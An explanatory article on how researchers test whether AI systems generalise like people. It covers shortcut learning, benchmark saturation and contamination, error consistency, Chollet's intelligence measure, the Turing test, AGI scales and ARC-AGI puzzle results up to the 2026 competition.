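# Tests of whether AI systems generalise as people do

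## What generalisation is and how a test can measure it

Generalisation is applying what one has learnt from some cases to new ones. Someone who has watched two or three hands of an unfamiliar card game can often play the next hand sensibly, although the cards are different. Machine learning uses the word more narrowly to mean doing well on cases that were not in the training data, the examples a system learnt from. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) write in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that people can generalise from very few examples and in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers have built many tests of whether AI systems can do the same, and the results do not all agree.

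Two results from November 2026 illustrate the difficulty. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each logical step. A printout would be far too long for any human to check, by his account in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof as correct a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That same week a team at Google published a set of elementary questions in *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly,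 Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and several models from different companies got it wrong.

The two results can't be compared directly, because Alpöge worked with Claude for months and had a checker that rejects faulty steps, while the mug question allows one reply and no checking. The team also deliberately wrote questions that at least one model had got wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models had made significant progress on such questions in the previous six months. Still, we would expect a person who can prove theorems to count mugs correctly.

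Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier" because AI systems can do some very hard tasks but fail at some easy ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of both. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts with doctorates scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%. Within roughly a year, the leading models had passed the experts. Yet in figures from 2026, robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. Success on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about another, so test designers have to check inferences about AI systems that examiners routinely make about people, such as that someone who writes a good essay can read.

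### Training data, test data and shortcuts

The standard way to measure generalisation is to collect many examples, shuffle them, and hold some back as test data. The system learns from the rest, the training data, and then answers the test cases. These cases are new to the system, and the shuffle ensures that they come from the same source as the training cases, with the same patterns and quirks.

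Mathematical theory supports this procedure, within limits. The Probably Approximately Correct framework gives conditions under which a system that has learnt from a random sample will probably make few errors on further cases from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases. Ilievski and colleagues note that no guarantee holds in general for *out-of-distribution* cases, which differ systematically from the system's training data. A photograph of a cow on a beach is out-of-distribution for a system whose training photographs all show cows on grass.

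A small invented example shows why a high score on held-out data can carry over so badly. Suppose a program has to work out which words belong to a club. In its training data, BALLOON, COFFEE, LETTER and BUTTON are members, and CAT, SUN, DOG and BOX are not. The intended rule is that members contain a double letter, but the members also happen to be longer than four letters, and to have more than one vowel. Each of these three rules fits the training data perfectly, so there is no reason in the data to prefer one. The table gives the number of words, out of four, that each rule sorts correctly in three tests.

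| Test words | Double letter | Longer than four letters | More than one vowel |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEPPER, RABBIT, MAP, PEN (same kind as the training words) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| BEE, ZOO, BRANCH, STRONG (length reversed) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| EGG, ADD, GARDEN, PLANET (length and vowels reversed) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The length rule and the vowel rule are *shortcuts*, rules that give right answers on the usual test but fail when an incidental feature changes. The usual test can't distinguish either one from the intended rule, even with a thousand more words of the same kind. A changed test can rule out only the shortcuts that its changes break. I think the middle row is the more worrying one for test designers, because it exposes the length rule but gives the vowel rule full marks.

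Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer indicated the shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learnt to classify the pictures by the position of the shapes rather than their appearance.

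In a more serious case from the same paper, a system for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learnt to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, although rats see colour poorly. It turned out that they were navigating by the smell of the paint. Calling an answer "intended" also involves a judgement by the tester. A person who saw only the eight club words might well settle on length, and it would be unfair to call that a failure of intelligence. A good test therefore needs an intended answer that people can find from the information it provides, which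 is one reason to try it on people first.

### Benchmarks and what can distort them

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, is a typical one. It has reached *saturation*, the point at which scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer distinguishes between systems. Leading models passed 90% on it some time ago, and Margondai and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in the official answers to 6.5% of its questions. A difference of a point or two between high-scoring models may therefore be due more to errors in the answer key than to differences in what the models can do.

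*Contamination*, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in the training data, is a more serious problem because it turns a test of generalisation into a test of memory. Ilievski and colleagues cite an early comparison in which ChatGPT did surprisingly well on every benchmark published before its release and much worse on every later one. Companies rarely publish the training data of their large models, so an outsider who calls a question out-of-distribution is often making an educated guess.

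Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what information it receives and retains during a test and which tools it can use. A harness that lets a model run a calculator can raise its arithmetic score without any change to the model. Some testers avoid this problem by asking single questions without tools, while others include the harness on purpose because they want to measure what the whole system can do. Either choice is reasonable, but scores obtained with different harnesses can't be used to compare the models alone.

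The last ingredient is the *human baseline*, the score of a described group of people on the same tasks. The description matters because the score depends on who the people are and the conditions they work under. In one comparison that Margondai and colleagues discuss, a model system reached the right diagnosis in 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists working on extreme cases, and they were not allowed to use search engines or consult colleagues. The 20% is therefore a sound baseline for generalists working alone on very unusual cases, but it doesn't measure how well the medical profession as a whole diagnoses such patients.

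### Three ways of being like a person

Whether a system generalises "as people do" involves three questions that have to be answered separately: whether its average score is as high as a person's, whether its mistakes are like a person's, and whether it needs as little experience as a person does.

Most benchmarks use only the average score, which is the easiest thing to measure and often what a buyer cares about. But two systems can reach the same average by different methods, and they will then give different answers on cases outside the test.

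To compare mistakes, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. Let two observers look at the same pictures, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares that they name correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will still both be right or both be wrong on a share of the pictures equal to

$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this, as a fraction of the most that was possible:

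$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}},$$

where $c_{obs}$ is the agreement that actually occurred. Take two observers who each get 80 out of 100 pictures right. By luck alone they would share about 4 of their 20 mistakes, which gives $c_{exp} = 0.68$ and $\kappa = 0$. If they share 12 mistakes, they agree on 84 pictures and $\kappa$ is 0.5. If they share all 20, it is 1.

By this measure, sixteen image-recognition networks tested in 2020 agreed with one another even more than people did. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero, both on line drawings and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Those networks are now old, and in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to a wider range of models, using blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted pictures. They found that models which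 handle both pictures and language made the most consistently human-like mistakes, but that in general no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another.

"Out-of-distribution" is defined relative to a training set, but a person does not have one, or at least nobody has a list of everything that a given person has seen. Xu and colleagues therefore graded each distortion by how far it lowered people's accuracy. In 11 of 65 conditions, people did not measurably beat guessing. Comparing errors in those conditions is of little use, since people hardly agree even among themselves. Very easy pictures produce too few errors to compare. Two systems that use the same method must make similar mistakes, but similar mistakes do not prove that they use the same method.

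The question about experience is harder to pose fairly, because a tester can give people and models the same examples but not the same past experience. According to Margondai and colleagues, children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. By that count people learn far more from much less language, but the count leaves out everything that a child sees, touches and tries, as well as whatever evolution has built in. Ilievski and colleagues similarly note that a person who learns from a handful of examples is drawing on a lifetime of regularities observed in nature. Whether someone who spots the double letters in the club words needed only eight examples, or also several years of spelling, depends on where one starts to count.

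### The kinds of evidence

Some researchers work on definitions, because a test of "general" ability needs an account of what would count as general. Others give people and models problems whose rules neither has seen, and compare the scores; the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI are the best-known example. A third approach is to change the names, numbers or layout of a familiar problem and check whether the test-taker still answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* does this with groups of closely related questions.

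Other experiments also control the training. A researcher who trains a system on one kind of data and tests it on another knows exactly what is new to it. This is seldom possible with a commercial model, but the systems in these experiments are usually smaller. In adversarial search, a person or a program looks for inputs that make a system fail. One success proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how often ordinary users would meet it. Records of real work come closest to showing that, because the cases appear in the proportions in which they occur, but nobody has controlled which cases are new or how hard they are.

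## What has been proposed as a sign of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Researchers disagree about how broad that is, and about what would show that a system has it. Proposed signs include skill at many tasks, the ability to learn new ones, conversation that passes as human, and work that somebody will pay for.

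### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Skill at chess once seemed a good sign of general intelligence. In 1973 Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI and psychology, wrote that the game involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many people expected that a program would need these abilities too if it was to beat everyone at chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world. The Google researcher François Chollet writes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the victory taught researchers how to build a chess program but almost nothing about human thought. Neither the program nor the knowledge gained from building it could be applied to anything except similar board games.

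It was a mistake to judge a machine's skill at chess as if the machine were a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learnt it, and could probably learn other things in the same way. A program's skill is not evidence that it can learn other things, because its developers can produce that skill by building in their own knowledge or by training the program on enormous amounts of data.

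Chollet shows how far data alone can go by imagining a program that only stores situations together with good responses. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, although it hardly generalises at all. OpenAI Five, a real system, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When the public got to play against it, players who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

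Chollet therefore grades systems by how much can change before they fail. A program that has worked out every position in noughts and crosses doesn't generalise at all, because nothing in the game can be new to it. *Local* generalisation means handling new cases from a familiar source, such as more photographs of cats and dogs. A test on shuffled, held-back data measures this. *Broad* generalisation means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. His example is a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen. *Extreme* generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly other intelligent animals, could do this.

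It also matters to whom a task is new. Suppose an engineer works out how to solve a type of puzzle from an intelligence test and writes the solution as a program. The next puzzle of that type is new to the program but not to the engineer. This happened in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of this kind. Chollet uses *system-centric* generalisation for success on cases new to the system, and *developer-aware* generalisation for success on cases new to both the system and its developers. Only the second excludes skill that the developers have supplied.

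### Chollet's formula

If developers can buy skill, a measure of intelligence has to take account of the price. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over some range of tasks. In simplified form,

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T\cdot\frac{GD}{P+E}\,\right].$$

The average is over all tasks $T$ in the range. The threshold $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value the tester places on solving it. The other three terms are amounts of information, which Chollet measures by the length of computer programs. Let $S$ be the shortest program that solves the task.

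- $GD$, the *generalisation difficulty*, is the share of $S$ that someone would still have to work out if they had both the original learner and the shortest program that handles all the training cases.
- $P$, the *priors*, is the share of $S$ that is already present in the learner before training.
- $E$, the *experience*, is the relevant and new information that the learner receives during training, as a fraction of the length of $S$.

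The full formula also averages over the possible courses of training, so a learner that reaches the threshold only half the time gets about half the credit.

Suppose the shortest program that plays an invented card game well is 1,000 bits long. Two learners start with built-in knowledge worth 200 of those bits, so $P=0.2$ for both. They watch the same recorded games, which contain another 300 relevant bits. The remaining 500 are in neither the built-in knowledge nor the recordings, so $GD=0.5$ for both. The fast learner absorbs everything in one viewing, so its experience is 0.3. The slow learner has to watch the recordings many times. Chollet counts the same information again whenever it reaches a learner that has not yet absorbed it, so experience can exceed 1. Suppose the slow learner's is 1.8. A third program has 950 of the bits written in by its author and needs no training. At most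 50 bits remain to be worked out, so its $GD$ is at most 0.05.

All three end up playing equally well. With $\omega_T$ and $\theta_T$ set to 1, their scores on this task are as follows.

| Learner | $GD$ | $P$ | $E$ | $GD/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| Pre-programmed | at most 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | at most about 0.05 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the two learners equally, but by Chollet's measure the fast learner is four times as intelligent as the slow one. Although the slow learner needed six times as much experience, the ratio is only four because the measure also counts priors, which were the same for both.

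Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests. He argues that a fair comparison between a person and a machine needs the same tasks, the same threshold of skill and similar prior knowledge. He suggests restricting that knowledge to what infants seem to be born with, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He built the ARC-AGI puzzles on these principles. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs them, and its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts a system as an AGI if it can acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

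That is a very demanding standard, and any actual test can only sample it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, raises the concern that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet's paper partly answers this by asking test designers to show statistically that success on the test predicts success on real tasks. The objection can then be checked empirically for each test, and it does not count against the definition itself.

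For simplicity, Chollet's definition also assumes that the learner starts afresh on every task, whereas a person keeps what they learnt from earlier ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026) proposes testing whether a system can do the same by giving it a long series of puzzles and then freezing what it has learnt. New examples of the old puzzles show whether the system has kept its skills, and 100 puzzles from outside the series show whether those skills help with anything else.

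### Passing as a person

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, a test that doesn't require a definition of intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a controlled Turing test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. In some games, OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and doesn't know much about the world. Judges took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. When it was told only to convince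 the judge that it was human, the figure was 36%. Judges took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time.

Chollet had objected years earlier that the Turing test relies on unreliable judges who have no clear definition of intelligence. The result for ELIZA gives his objection some support, because several judges chose it as the human for being sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI system. But judges chose ELIZA only 23% of the time, far below the 50% that guessing would produce, so they could tell people from a weak machine. And to win a game, GPT-4.5 had to seem more human to the judge than a real person did.

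This reply works well if the test is taken as a measure of imitation, but less well if it is taken as a sign of general intelligence. The same model, GPT-4.5, succeeded twice as often when its manner changed. Jones and Bergen see little point in asking whether the model or the people who wrote its instructions deserve the credit, since a developer could train the same manner into the model. Even if that is so, it doesn't make the manner a sign of intelligence. Only about 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and small talk was much more common. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests whether a system is humanlike and is not a direct test of intelligence.

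### Levels and test batteries

Other researchers compare machines with people on tasks, as benchmarks do, but over a much wider range. The best-known scale comes from *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that grades systems by how well they perform and how general they are. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the thresholds. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as half of skilled adults on most tasks (the 50th percentile). "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better performance than any human. On this scale, the Go program AlphaGo was a narrow system at the "Virtuoso" level, while the general systems of about 2024 were only "Emerging", the level below "Competent".

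A system's place on the scale depends heavily on what counts as "most tasks". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the scale treats every system as either narrow or general. They proposed five levels of breadth instead. Finer grades would help to describe a system that is good at law and programming but very bad at kitchen work, though somebody would still have to choose the tasks. The original scale does specify that the tasks are non-physical and include learning new skills.

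*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists derived from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to qualify as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on this scale in October 2025.

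| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so its total does not show how the systems of late 2026 would score. The rows are more informative than the total. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher there. The zero for long-term memory means the model could not keep what it learnt from one conversation to the next. Developers can partly hide this by giving a model a huge amount of text to consult at once, which Hendrycks and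 colleagues call a "contortion".

They concede that a total score can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

A more fundamental objection is that a test made for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Chollet points out that intelligence tests are designed for people who haven't practised for them, while AI developers can study the tasks in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their definition specifies abilities rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can rephrase questions or write new ones. This makes the test harder to prepare for but leaves more to the grader's judgement. GPT-5's score of 57 out of 100 also doesn't mean that it did better than 57% of people, because the scoring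 doesn't compare it with a sample of people.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with people on ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. AI systems and a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school would do the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools. Each system's profile would show what percentage of people it outperforms on each faculty.

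They set no single pass mark. By their account, a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in it. Well over half of all people would probably miss even the lower standard, because half fall below the median on any one faculty and a person would have to be above it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would manage this. They are in fact related, so the number would be larger. Even so, a system could fail this test and still be as capable overall as a typical adult.

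The paper illustrates the method with invented systems and gives no scores for real ones. Some faculties still lacked good tests, and Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public contest to design them. According to zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the contest covered attention, learning, social cognition, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning.

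### Work and profit

One could also look at what a system does in the economy instead of testing it. Burnell and colleagues trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Profit is a much cruder standard. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

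Profit is an unreliable sign of general intelligence because narrow products can be very profitable. Hendrycks and colleagues give the iPhone as an example. Profit also depends on prices, competition and the law, so the same system could pass a profit threshold one year and fail it the next.

A defender of economic definitions could answer that the test should be the work a system can do, not the profit it makes. The bar would then be close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. It is sensible to measure this to predict what will happen to jobs. But the tasks include physical work, so a system could fail because it lacks good hands, and a large collection of narrow programs could in principle pass.

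### Does it matter how a system learnt?

The main disagreement is over whether skill gained through extensive training is a sign of general intelligence. Suppose a system has trained on so many examples of every existing job that it does each one as well as a skilled adult. It would do well on the Levels of AGI scale and earn a lot of money. Chollet's formula might still give it a score near zero, because nearly all its skill would have come from those examples.

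The argument for ignoring a system's training history is practical, since a patient who needs a diagnosis has little reason to care how many scans the system has studied. Burnell and colleagues likewise judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it, partly so that their framework can apply to any kind of system.

The opposing argument is that jobs change. The imagined system would get stuck on the first task its training did not cover, and somebody would have to collect more data. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation argued that the reasoning models of the time had this limitation. They could automate a field if they already contained enough knowledge of it and there was an exact way to check answers, but both were expensive to supply. The foundation added that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a field in this way. That contrast seems too strong, since few people reason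 well about contract law without studying it. But people usually manage the first day of an unfamiliar job without thousands of worked examples.

Much of the dispute goes away if one separates the resources used to build a system from the number of examples it then needs to learn a new task. That number affects performance directly, as long as the test includes tasks that are really new. The performance-based proposals already partly account for this kind of learning. The Levels of AGI scale counts learning new skills among its tasks, Burnell and colleagues list learning as a faculty, and Hendrycks and colleagues give ten points for storing new information. A system's score on Chollet's own puzzles is the share it solves, which reflects efficiency because each puzzle gives only a few examples to learn from.

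The formula does not clearly settle whether an enormous original training should disqualify a system, because the result depends on where one starts to count, as it did in the comparison of language models with children. The relevant training text counts as experience if the learner is the blank network, but as part of the priors if the learner is the finished model. A system that could learn unfamiliar tasks from as few examples as a person needs would reasonably count as general, however much text it had been trained on. The extent of its training is mainly a reason to check very carefully that the tasks are unfamiliar.

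Efficiency can also be measured by cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost-efficiency. Chollet's formula counts information and leaves out money, energy and computing time, which he discusses as separate measures. A system can therefore learn efficiently, in the sense that it solves a puzzle from only three examples, and still be very wasteful because it needs a vast and expensive search to do so.

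### Should the mistakes be human too?

Of these proposals, only the Turing test rewards human weaknesses. A machine that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers would reveal that it was not human. Jones and Bergen found that judges were especially accurate when they chose a witness as the human because it did not know something.

It would be odd to require a general intelligence to share people's weaknesses. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points when there are only a few. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. A system that was good at both tasks would be more capable than a person, and a sensible test would not mark it down for that difference.

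Human-like mistakes are a useful clue, though not proof, that a system works the way people do. The kind of mistakes a system makes also matters to anyone who works with it. Offices use proofreaders and second signatures to catch familiar human errors, and a machine's rarer but stranger errors may get past them. That is a good reason to study a system's mistakes before relying on it, but not a reason to deny that it is general. Strange mistakes on tasks that almost everyone can do, such as counting mugs, need no extra penalty, because they already lower the score on any test broad enough to include those tasks.

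## Grid puzzles with unknown rules: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of small visual puzzles, each with its own unstated rule that the solver must work out from a few examples. François Chollet published the first set in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence, and the ARC Prize Foundation released the harder second set in March 2025. AI systems did badly on the first set for five years. The best now score above 90% on both, but it is still unclear how much general ability such scores require.

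### One puzzle from start to finish

A puzzle, or task, usually shows two to five pairs of grids. Each pair consists of an input and the output that the puzzle's rule produces from it. The solver then has to produce the output for a new input. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2026).

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a simple task in which every input is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in each row. The grey cell's position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. The grids below are invented examples of such a rule. A `#` is a grey cell, a dot is a black one, and the letters stand for red, yellow and blue.

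```
First pair          Second pair         Test
. . #    B B B      # . .    R R R      . # .    ? ? ?
. # .    Y Y Y      . # .    Y Y Y      . . #    ? ? ?
# . .    R R R      # . .    R R R      # . .    ? ? ?
```

The first pair fits more than one rule. A row's colour could depend on its place in the grid, with the top row turning blue, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red, or it could depend on where the row's grey cell is. The second pair rules out the first possibility, because its top row turns red. The second possibility fits all six rows, which turn red if the grey cell is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle and blue if it is on the right. The answer to the test is therefore a yellow row, a blue row and a red row.

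A solver gets two attempts at each test input, and an attempt counts only if every cell is correct. Random guessing will almost never succeed, because even a three-by-three grid can be filled with ten colours in a billion ways.

Solvers need no prior knowledge beyond the basic grasp of objects, numbers and geometry that Chollet allows in a fair test, which psychologists call *core knowledge*. *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on that year's competition by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), notes that children typically acquire it before the age of four. No task needs language or facts about the world. The grey-cell task needs only the ideas of a row and of left, middle and right. Solvers must infer the link between position and colour from the examples, and that link doesn't help with the next task, which has a different rule.

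ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks, 120 public evaluation tasks and 240 hidden tasks. Half of the hidden tasks are *semi-private*, which means the foundation has never published them but has sent them to commercial models through the companies' servers, so they could have leaked. The other 120 are *private* and have never been sent to an outside model. Competition entries run on the contest's own computers without an internet connection, so they can be scored on the private tasks, but the big commercial models can't. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, 100 semi-private tasks and 100 private tasks.

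### Program search

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force program search. In this method, a programmer writes a library of small operations, such as rotating the grid, keeping only the largest object or filling enclosed areas. The computer tries chains of these operations on the example inputs and keeps any chain that produces all the example outputs. It then applies that chain to the test input.

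This works only if the library contains the right operations and the chain is short. With 100 operations, there are a million possible chains of three and ten billion of five. Even so, different teams solved different tasks, and together they solved 49% of the private set. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that nearly half the tasks might be solvable with enough computing power and little abstract reasoning.

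A chain that fits the examples can also be wrong. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes a modern search system that solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but only 3 of the 120 in ARC-AGI-2. On the harder set, searching for longer found more programs that fitted the examples but did not solve any more tasks. The extra programs were shortcuts, like the length rule for the club words.

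One remedy is to prefer simple programs. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a system that looks for the program that describes the examples most compactly. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, for a few thousandths of a cent per task. That is respectable for a system with no neural network, but well below what other methods have reached.

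### Test-time training and reasoning models

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was only about 34%. The next large gain came from *test-time training*, in which a network that has finished its ordinary training is trained further on each new puzzle.

Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs. The software hides the output of one pair and trains the network to produce it, with the other two pairs as examples. It repeats this for each pair, which gives three training exercises. To make more, it rotates and reflects all the grids in the puzzle, or swaps colours throughout. The four rotations and their mirror images turn the three exercises into 24, not counting colour swaps. After this training, the network produces an output for the real test input.

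A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 competition in this way, with 53.5% on the private tasks. Their software also compared candidate answers by the probability the network assigned to them when the puzzle was presented in several orientations. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but did not release its code, so it was ineligible for a prize.

In December 2024, soon after the competition, a preview version of OpenAI's model o3 scored 76% on the semi-private tasks, at an estimated $200 per task. With far more computing it scored 88%, at an estimated $20,000 per task. o3 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. It can propose a rule, find that one of the examples contradicts it and try another, without changing the network. The preview version was not available to buy, and the version that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.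 By early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 per task, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*.

### ARC-AGI-2 and refinement loops

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules more complicated. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, it has to place objects one after another, each in a position that depends on the last. The designers also tried to exclude tasks that brute-force search could solve.

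Scores fell sharply on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025 the released o3, at its medium setting, got 3% on the semi-private tasks. The ARChitects' system got 2.5%, down from 56% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues do not generally treat scores below 5% as meaningful, so neither system had shown that it could solve the new puzzles at all.

Much of the progress later that year came from *refinement loops*, in which a program repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and uses the errors to improve it. On the grey-cell task, a first proposal might be that the top row always turns blue. Checking this against the second pair shows that the top row should be red, so the next proposal takes the grey cells into account. The method suits these puzzles because the examples provide an exact check, which many real problems lack.

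The solution can take several forms. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) recounts that the researcher Jeremy Berman used a language model to write and revise rules in plain English, and reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task. The company Poetiq built a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers), repeatedly revises its draft of the output grid. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

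The table covers ARC-AGI-2 from its first months to the end of 2026. Competition entries had to finish all 240 hidden tasks within twelve hours on four modest graphics processors, an average of three minutes per task. The other systems had no such limit.

| Date | System | Competition limits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | no | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | yes | 24.03% |
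| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | no | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | no | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | no | 90.4% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | yes | 91.25% |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from ARC Prize (2025), and the one for Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also passed 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 that summer, as Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

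### The competition of 2026

The competition's main target was 85% on the private tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) announced that this would be the benchmark's last year in the contest. The foundation published the results on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. All the winning solutions are open source and run offline.

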